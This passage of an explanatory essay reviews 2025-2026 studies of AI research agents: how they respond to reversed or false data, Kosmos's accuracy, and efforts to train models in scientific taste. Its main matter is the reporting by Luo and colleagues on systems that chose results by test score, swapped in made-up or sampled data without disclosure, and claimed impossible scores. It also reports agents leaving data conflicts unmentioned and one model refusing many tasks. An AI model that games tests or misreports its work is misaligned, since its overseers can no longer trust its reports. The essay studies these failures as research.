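The multiple-choice format accounts for part of the failure. An agent could write that the evidence was missing, but it still had to pick one of the options. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, the agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never with the original data. The wording of some questions also made the original answer defensible. Read literally, a question about which gene "was used" is about what the researchers did, so PECAM1 remains the right answer even if the file changes.

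The test was also small. Only 18 of the benchmark's 193 questions were suitable, and most agents ran each version three times. Haiku, the weakest Claude model, met the stricter standard most often, at 56% compared with 35% for Opus and 31% for Sonnet. But all the agents fell to between 17% and 28% when Zhang and Li required an explicit statement that the evidence was missing, so Haiku's lead is weak evidence that knowing less makes an agent more scientific.

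### Doubting the data out loud

Sometimes an agent is right to keep the textbook answer. One question concerned RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the rod cells of the eye. Zhang and Li had altered the data so that the gene appeared to be active in the cone cells instead. In one run, Sonnet noticed this, concluded that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods" on the basis of known biology. It was right about both the biology and the column, but under Zhang and Li's standard the run counts as a failure to follow the evidence.

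Some invented figures show why Sonnet's reasoning was sound. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that RHO belongs to rods, and that 1 dataset in 100 has a labelling fault that would move it to cones. It then sees RHO in cones. There are two explanations:

- The textbook is wrong and the data are good: 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.001.
- The textbook is right and the data are faulty: 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01.

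The second is about ten times as likely, so the agent should keep answering "rods", with about 91% confidence. Physicists rejected OPERA's fast neutrinos for much the same reason.

But the same calculation has raised the chance that the dataset is faulty from 1% to 91%. Anyone who plans to use its other columns needs to know that, and other people need to know about the conflict in case it turns up again. If a second, independent dataset also put RHO in cones, the chance that the textbook was wrong would rise from 9% to about 91%. Nobody could make that calculation if the first agent had reported only "rods". A strong prior can justify doubting the data, but it gives no reason to hide the disagreement. An agent can follow Yudkowsky's advice and defy the data openly instead of explaining them away in private.

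Most of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict, but many of these agents had apparently registered that something was wrong. Zhang and Li also had the agents rate how well the data supported their answers. Runs that kept the original answer claimed full support only 13% of the time, compared with 84% for runs that followed the data.

A strong prior can't excuse all the cases either. Some questions were about which type of cell was most common in a sample, or how the mix of cells differed between patients. Nobody should be 99.9% sure of that in advance, yet when the data for these questions were reversed, the agents followed them only 67% of the time. The agents' doubts were also one-sided, arising when the data contradicted the expected answer. Weber's group had a similar habit of looking for faults when their gravitational waves didn't appear.

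### False results that nobody could catch

An agent that follows its data faithfully will also follow false data. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested for this by turning 30 neuroscience papers into a kind of game. The agent proposes a question and designs a study, and the software shows it the closest study from the paper and the result. Sometimes the software substitutes a false result. After each result, the agent can ask to redo the study, move on to another question or draw its conclusions. Cui counted a false result as spotted only if the agent immediately asked to redo the study.

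The models were o3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all released in 2025. When Cui showed them the false results in isolation and asked whether each was scientifically valid, many were right only about half the time. During the long task, they sometimes spotted an even smaller share of the false results. Cui suggests that agents focus so much on keeping a coherent story going that they stop checking results.

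Probably no one could have done much better with some of these results. Cui's procedure required each one to contradict the paper while being "subtle enough to be deceptive". Suppose the paper found that a drug makes certain neurons fire more often, and the false version says they fire less often. If both were plausible beforehand, no neuroscientist could tell from the sentence alone which was false. They would have to remember the paper or compare the result with others. A model that did well on results shown in isolation might only have remembered the papers better.

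The comparison between the two settings is also weak, because in isolation a model only had to answer the question, while in the game its doubts counted only if it used a turn to repeat the study. An agent that repeated 20% of the false results and 2% of the true ones would catch far fewer than half of the false ones, but it would still be ten times as likely to doubt a false result as a true one. Cui reports that the real agents also repeated true results far less often than false ones, which suggests that they could detect some of the false results but were reluctant to use a turn to check them.

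### Faults that a check could expose

A fairer test would plant faults that leave traces in the data. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) does this with real biological datasets, and includes undamaged ones so that an agent can't score well by objecting to everything. In one task, the agent has to find regions of DNA that carry a particular chemical mark. The mark covers broad regions, but the usual software's default setting is meant for narrow ones. With that setting, the program runs without reporting an error and produces a result that looks complete, but it splits the regions into fragments and underestimates their total length.

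Most of the models Huang and colleagues tested were newer than Cui's. The table gives average scores out of 100 for four of the eight models they ranked.

| Model | Checking data | Checking an analysis | Explaining evidence, including unexpected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86 | 77 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 79 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 82 | 63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 36 | 51 |

The newer models are far better than GPT-4.1, so results from older models probably understate what agents can now do. Claude Fable 5 refused so many tasks that Huang and colleagues left it out of the ranking, but it scored 83 and 84 on the data and analysis tasks it attempted.

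Perfect scores were less common. Across all the models, agents got full marks on 61% of the data tasks, 34% of the analysis tasks and 0.6% of the explanation tasks. The last figure sounds worse than it is, because full marks there also required an original hypothesis and a good experiment to test it. Agents sometimes lost marks for rejecting sound data. They also sometimes lost marks for recognising a problem but leaving it out of their conclusions, so this failure isn't limited to multiple-choice tests.

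Whether an agent notices a fault seems to depend a lot on whether the fault produces an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes 1,920 trials in which agents' software tools broke down in one of four ways. Three produced an error message, the fourth returned a wrong value in the right format, and detection depended on the error message. The tasks were not scientific, but laboratory faults often give no warning. OPERA's loose fibre, for example, produced normal-looking times.

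*Agon* (2026) reports an extreme case from a research system of the same name. A program meant to control a robot never touched its target in 1,280 attempts, and the system recorded every attempt as a normal completion. Videos from the robotics experiments showed grippers closing on empty air, and the agent accepted them as ordinary evidence. This is an anecdote about one system, but neither a strong prior nor a subtle forgery can explain the failure. The agent apparently never compared the videos with what a successful attempt should look like.

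Agents do sometimes catch mistakes that are easy to miss. According to *Infinity Machine* (2026), agents working on research problems reported several mistakes in the files their human operator had given them. One noticed that two benchmark files were identical, which would not have triggered any error message. Another found a flaw in the operator's mathematical code and documented a fix. The report gives no count of the mistakes the agents missed, so it doesn't show how reliably they catch them.

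### Where newer agents lose marks

Some failures that look like stubbornness may come from weak analysis. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026), agents operated simulated laboratory instruments. The models each met between 70% and 83% of the criteria for taking measurements, but only between 28% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 46% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the criteria for analysing them. An agent that can't work out what its measurements imply may not realise that they contradict its hypothesis.

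Zhang and Li found something similar on four problems with synthetic genetic data, where the agents had little knowledge to fall back on. In one, Opus estimated a difference of 1.87 between two groups, and −1.87 after Zhang and Li swapped them, so it had followed the evidence exactly. But the true difference was 2.40, and the benchmark gave it no marks either time.

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 800 complete research projects by eight combinations of model and software, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. They sorted the mistakes into 45 types and concluded that most arose because the agents weren't in the habit of checking their output against their findings and revising it when the two disagreed. That fits the other studies, but a model did most of the sorting, and the researchers had less confidence in the labels for failures of judgement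 than in those for concrete errors, such as a report that doesn't match its own code.

### Making agents keep a record

Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that better software around the model will solve the problem. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in performance, and the choice of software for 1.5%. Giving agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run helped with procedural tasks, but in tasks that required testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution.

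However, they compared only two simple kinds of software, and neither made the agent keep track of its beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes software that has the agent record how probable each hypothesis is and tie each change in probability to a particular piece of evidence. Without this software, the agent went from hypotheses to tests to evidence to new hypotheses, and never stated a belief and updated it. *EvoSCM* (2026) similarly has the agent maintain several competing causal models and revise them as results come in.

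A record like this makes it harder for the agent to leave a conflict unmentioned, but it can't make the agent test the hypotheses it favours severely. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, the hypotheses that the agent had rated most probable at the start tended to survive. The paper acknowledges that they may have deserved to survive, or that the agent may have tested them too leniently.

Another approach is to have separate agents do the checking. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes using audit agents, which inspect the code and records behind a claim, to prevent test data from leaking into training and to detect prohibited downloads. An auditor has no explanation of its own to defend, which should help if Cui is right about why agents stop checking. But if it uses the same model as the first agent, it may share that agent's assumptions about what the answer should be.

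None of this helps an agent that never looks in the right place. Cang recommends that an agent spread its early measurements across the widest gaps, then concentrate on anything odd it finds. In the test, always measuring the middle of the widest gap reached the peak by the sixth round in 30 of the 32 trials, which would have left plenty of time for follow-up. But Cang had chosen which of the three inputs this method would search, an advantage the models didn't have.

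## Kosmos, and models trained to judge which findings matter

In most of the tests in the last section, somebody knew the right answer in advance, but nobody has the answers when a system explores a new dataset. The system will also produce far more results than anyone wants to read, so it has to decide which ones matter. The American company Edison Scientific released a system of this kind, called Kosmos, in November 2025.

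### How Kosmos works

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective, such as finding out how cooling protects the brains of mice. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe what happens next:

1. Kosmos starts up to ten tasks at once. Some agents write and run code to analyse the data, while others search the scientific literature.
2. It adds a summary of each result to a shared record, which its makers call a structured world model.
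3. It uses that record to propose the next set of tasks.
4. It repeats the cycle for up to 12 hours, then writes three or four reports. Every statement in them links to a piece of code or a published paper.

In an average run, Kosmos performs 166 data analyses and reads about 1,500 papers. The shared record lets a literature search follow up on a finding from an analysis several cycles earlier.

Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers behind the statements. The published results are only percentages, but just one set of whole-number counts fits all of them.

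| Type of statement | Accurate | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Kosmos's interpretations, which combine results with the literature to explain what the results mean, were right little more than half the time. With only 19 examples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

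In the study of cooled mice, Kosmos correctly found that the cold brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, as the scientists who collected the data had also concluded. But its interpretation went too far when it tried to rule out that the brains were making nucleotides from scratch. The data gave only the amount of each substance at one moment, which isn't enough to work out how fast a cell is making it.

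Accuracy is also not enough, because a true statement can be useless. In the company's announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) warn that the system often "chases statistically significant yet scientifically irrelevant findings". They often run it several times on the same objective to see where it goes. Scientists who tried Kosmos reported more valuable findings from longer runs, but Rodriques and Hinks say longer runs are also more likely to chase chance correlations. They suspect that runs would start to lose value beyond some length.

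Some of this follows from the number of analyses. If each of the 166 tested one relationship that did not exist, about eight would look significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance. Particle physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect and correct for it. A correction would remove most of the flukes, but not the correlations that are real but unimportant.

### Three claims about radiation

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) checked three claims Kosmos had made about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. For each claim, they asked how often genes picked at random would do as well as the ones Kosmos had picked.

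Kosmos generated the claim that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that helps prevent cancer. In the data, the correlation was weak and in the opposite direction to the one claimed, and 76% of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the claim false, but "unsupported" would be fairer. The data covered only four cell lines, which can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in 12. Kosmos should not have presented any pattern in so few cell lines as an interesting discovery.

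The next claim was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, would predict how breast cancer cells responded. OGT did no better than many random genes. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39% of random genes equalled. Nusrat and Nusrat count this as a clear success, but Kosmos had the same data when it chose the gene. If it had 20,000 genes to choose from, about 80 would have done as well, and a thorough search would have found one. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that a proper test would need new data.

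The last claim was that 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. They ranked patients better than 98% of random gene sets did, but 37% of random sets separated high-risk from low-risk patients at least as strongly. Random sets probably do this well because many genes reflect how fast a tumour is growing, so almost any large enough group of them has some predictive value.

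Nobody could have told these three claims apart by reading Kosmos's explanations. Nusrat and Nusrat note that Kosmos fluently explains why a result makes biological sense, and that this can hide how weak the evidence is.

### The experiments left out of the paper

Nusrat and Nusrat could recalculate the results because the data were public. It is harder to find out how many other results a system produced before choosing which to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied this problem in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them.

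Machine-learning researchers normally set aside some of their data, the test set, until they have chosen a method, because choosing a method by its test score inflates that score. Suppose a system tries 20 useless methods on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each will score about 50%, give or take 1.6 points, and the best of the 20 will probably score about 53%. A paper that reports only the best one will seem to show a small improvement over chance.

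Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five completed experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that experiment before the change, but picked it in 49% of trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were therefore using test scores to decide what to pursue or report.

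The two systems also sometimes replaced the data they were given with a smaller sample or made-up data, and didn't always disclose this in the paper. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues had secretly marked wrong answers as correct for 20% or 30% of the test questions, so no honest method should have scored much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had no information about the wrong answers, but it did have the best previous score, 80% or 70%, so a careful researcher in its position would have treated a perfect score as an anomaly and looked for the fault.

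Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to find such problems in several hundred projects, half of them flawed. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. For selective reporting, the logs raised the share of flawed projects it caught from 32% to 67%. It wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound projects with or without them.

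A stronger model would probably do better with the logs, but it couldn't do much better with the paper alone, because a system that tried 20 methods and one that tried a single method could write the same paper. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals to require the logs. Even then, accusations would need checking, because if one project in ten reported its results selectively, nearly four in five of this auditor's accusations would be wrong.

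Some systems use another model to decide which results to keep. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that The AI Scientist runs an automated reviewer on its own papers for this purpose. The survey also reports that such reviewers tend to overrate papers written by language models, and to give higher scores for confident overclaiming and lower scores for disclosing risks. *DiscoveryAgent* describes a system that keeps its reviewer off while exploring a dataset and has it criticise the work only once the system is testing a specific hypothesis.

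### Giving up too soon

Kosmos tends to follow too many leads, but other agents have abandoned good ones too early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two AI papers that were not yet public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

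The agents began with hypotheses similar to the original authors' and handled all the programming with little help. But they tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

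A small test that finds nothing is a poor reason to drop an idea. Suppose, for example, that an idea has a 30% chance of being right. A small experiment would detect a real effect 40% of the time, and would seem to find one 5% of the time when there was none. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right falls only to 21%. If the experiment were large enough to detect a real effect 90% of the time, finding nothing would reduce the chance to about 4%.

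The agents asked for criticism from AI reviewers, who found many of the faults that the human experts later found but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

They were better at doubting individual results. When a replication on another model seemed to overturn one agent's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The other agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method and gave up its main claim when the rival method performed better. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented its results.

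Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written them, and had their own favourite approaches to the questions. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems, so the choice of model was probably not the main cause.

### Training a judge on citations

If current systems are poor at choosing what to pursue, training might improve their choices. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this using citations in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They define "taste" as the ability to recognise and propose ideas that will have a lasting impact.

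They made about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers. Each pair contained two papers from the same field and period, one with clearly more citations than the other. A language model, the judge, was given both titles and abstracts and had to pick the paper with more citations.

For each pair, the judge wrote several answers, each with its reasoning. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The training software then compared each answer with the others in its group:

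advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those with a positive advantage, without anyone specifying what makes a paper important.

The table shows results for one of the larger judges, based on the open-weight model Qwen3-30B. An answer counted as correct only if the judge picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

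| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Conference reviewers' scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The judge did well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, so its success didn't come only from memorizing which papers were famous. A version trained only on computer science papers also got better at judging mathematics and physics papers. But GPT-5.4, a general model without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test, so a strong model may already have most of this ability.

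Next, Tong and colleagues used a smaller judge to train a generator, which reads a paper and proposes several ideas for follow-up research. The judge compares every idea with every other. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins, so an idea that beats five of seven rivals gets 5/7, or about 0.71.

Three other language models compared ideas from the larger of two trained generators with ideas from the original model and voted on which had more potential. The trained generator's ideas won 81.5% of the time. However, a generator trained with an ordinary model as its judge also won 73% of the time, so most of the improvement did not depend on citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas.

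### What citations leave out

The obvious objection is that citations measure popularity. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge bases its choice partly on "citation momentum" and on whether the topic will stay in demand. That is a sensible way to predict citations, but it has little to do with whether a paper is correct.

They tried to rule out the simplest forms of this objection. The judge still improved when both papers in a pair were linked to the same researcher, and when both were on similar topics, so it wasn't just picking famous names or fashionable subjects. Its success at predicting reviewers' scores is better evidence, because conference reviewers read a paper before it has had time to collect many citations. But reviewers follow fashions too, and a judge that had learned to recognise popular work would also be expected to predict online attention, as this one did.

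Citation counts are an especially bad guide to which anomalies matter. Papers about the 750 GeV bump must have been cited many times, though the bump was only noise. An important result can also go uncited for years, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation. Astronomers can often check a "real" or "bogus" label against later images, but no later observation can show that a citation count misrepresents a finding's importance.

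*TastyBench*, an early-stage project, measured taste by how quickly a paper collects citations and found models "quite bad" at predicting this. Its developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of taste. Tong and colleagues probably got better results partly because they kept only pairs of papers with a clear difference in citations.

### Comparing proposals with later research

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, judged research proposals by what scientists went on to do. They gave agents access to the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers published in 2026.

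Two papers by human researchers rarely present the same idea, so Zhong and colleagues first measured how well the 2026 papers matched one another. The agents reached about 26% of that level of agreement in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. They often chose the same problems as human researchers but seldom the same way of solving them. Having the agents write up to 17 times as many proposals did little to raise either figure.

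To check whether proposals with no human counterpart were brilliant ideas that everyone else had missed, eleven reviewers assessed 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the papers' chance of success at 71 on average and the agents' proposals at 50. Proposals with no human counterpart scored lowest, at 47. This suggests most of them were weak ideas, though the reviewers came from the same research community and may have shared its blind spots.

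A model can match human research without producing good ideas. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave it the lowest ratings. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models now available.

Judging a proposal may be no easier for a model than writing one. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. Zhong and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that models rate unsound ideas as sound.

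### Whose judgement should a model learn?

A model can learn good judgement from people only if those people roughly agree on what good judgement is. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude. At first the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement rose to 68% for the judgements they felt strongly confident about. Some of the original disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal.

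Baig and colleagues built their test from 92 comparisons in which the confident ratings were far apart. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because there were so few comparisons, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so even Fable may be no better than guessing. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test can't show whether the researchers or the models were better at picking work that would succeed.

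If researchers disagree because they want different things, a model could instead learn what one person wants. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, built a system that scores each proposal on six qualities, including novelty, importance and depth. It starts with general weights for these qualities, then adjusts the weights and adds rules to suit one researcher. It might learn that someone cares more about broad usefulness than novelty.

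Seven quantum-computing researchers each made 15 comparisons to train the system and 10 more to test it. Two of them made opposite choices between the same proposals. The system scored 69.3% overall, while its general model, with no personal adjustment, scored 68.0%, a difference of about one of the 70 test comparisons. The study shows that researchers can disagree sharply, but gives little evidence that 15 comparisons are enough for the system to learn how their judgments differ.

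In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected far more data from fewer people. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas. The team trained a separate model on each researcher's ratings, and also trained models on ratings by three language models.

| Ratings used for training | Correct about researcher 1 | Correct about researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher's | 77% | 80% |
| The other researcher's | 75% | 75% |
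| Language models' | 54–67% | 46–62% |

Each researcher's ratings predicted the other's preferences almost as well as the researcher's own, and much better than any language model's ratings did. Two people can't represent scientists in general, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using one language model to teach another what scientists value. This concern may apply to Tong and colleagues' generator, which learned from one model and was then tested by three others.

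### Choosing ideas is not judging anomalies

All these models choose between papers or proposals, and none has to decide whether an odd reading is worth a week's work. The papers in Tong and colleagues' pairs had also already passed their authors' checks, so the judge was given few of the artefacts that are common in ordinary laboratory work.

BrainBench, an older test published in 2024 by a group led from University College London, dealt more directly with experimental results. Models and neuroscientists saw two versions of a paper's abstract, one real and one with altered findings. The models picked the real version about 81% of the time, compared with 63% for the neuroscientists. Models have done less well in later, more realistic tests. For example, they often failed to question false findings that Cui hid in a long neuroscience investigation.

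Doing well on BrainBench means knowing which result to expect. That is useful because nobody can notice an anomaly without an expectation, and it may also help a model estimate a prior probability. But a model that always picks the more expected result will be wrong whenever the surprising one is true. To learn which surprises to trust, it would need many examples of surprising results, each labeled with its cause.

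### What laboratories don't publish

Few such examples reach print. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the text used to train language models leaves out the tacit knowledge of people who work in laboratories and the record of what failed. They say failures are missing because journals prefer positive results and authors rarely describe the approaches they gave up.

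Their main example is the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in batteries. Experienced chemists know which published recipes tend to produce impurities, and which conductivity measurements reflect the sample's shape more than the material. They also know which materials several laboratories have tried and dropped without publishing the failures. A model with access only to the papers would have no record of those failures and might recommend the same materials again.

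Bisht and colleagues also think that training on published work biases a model against results that contradict it. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which crystallographers thought impossible. It came from a new kind of solid, the quasicrystal, and Shechtman later won a Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues suspect that a model would have dismissed the pattern. But many crystallographers rejected it too, so the example doesn't show that a model would have done worse.

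Asking several models may not help much. Bisht and colleagues had 12 models from four companies suggest new hypotheses based on published papers. For materials science papers, ten suggestions from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, compared with 3.6 when each suggestion came from a different model. Checking a result with a second model is therefore a poor substitute for checking it with a second instrument, because the second model has probably learned the same assumptions from much the same text.

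The missing knowledge matters in practice. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a program on records of chemical reactions that included unpublished failures. The program predicted the conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists.

That study also suggests an answer to the argument, because the laboratory had kept a record of failures that were missing from journals, and a program could learn from it. Bisht and colleagues themselves recommend collecting failed experiments, as well as videos of laboratory work with comments by experienced researchers. They doubt only that more published papers, larger models or better software around the models will fill the gap.

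Experts can also put some tacit knowledge into written instructions, as the astronomers did for Gemini. This is harder when the experts don't know which details matter, as with Collins's laser builders.

Agents can also learn from their own failures. A human researcher may forget an abandoned experiment or never mention it, but software can log every attempt, and Luo and colleagues found that such logs contain much that the finished papers leave out. Bisht and colleagues propose that AI systems publicly register each hypothesis before testing it. This would make selective reporting easier to catch, and the failed hypotheses would become training data for later systems. Simulators could easily provide many more failures, although a simulated instrument fails only in ways its programmers anticipated.

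Physical experiments are slower, and logging their results doesn't label them. A log may record that a sample failed on Monday and worked on Thursday, but not why. Even a complete record of the failures that Woo and Walsh observed would contain many anomalies that nobody could label unless someone spent extra time finding out what had gone wrong.
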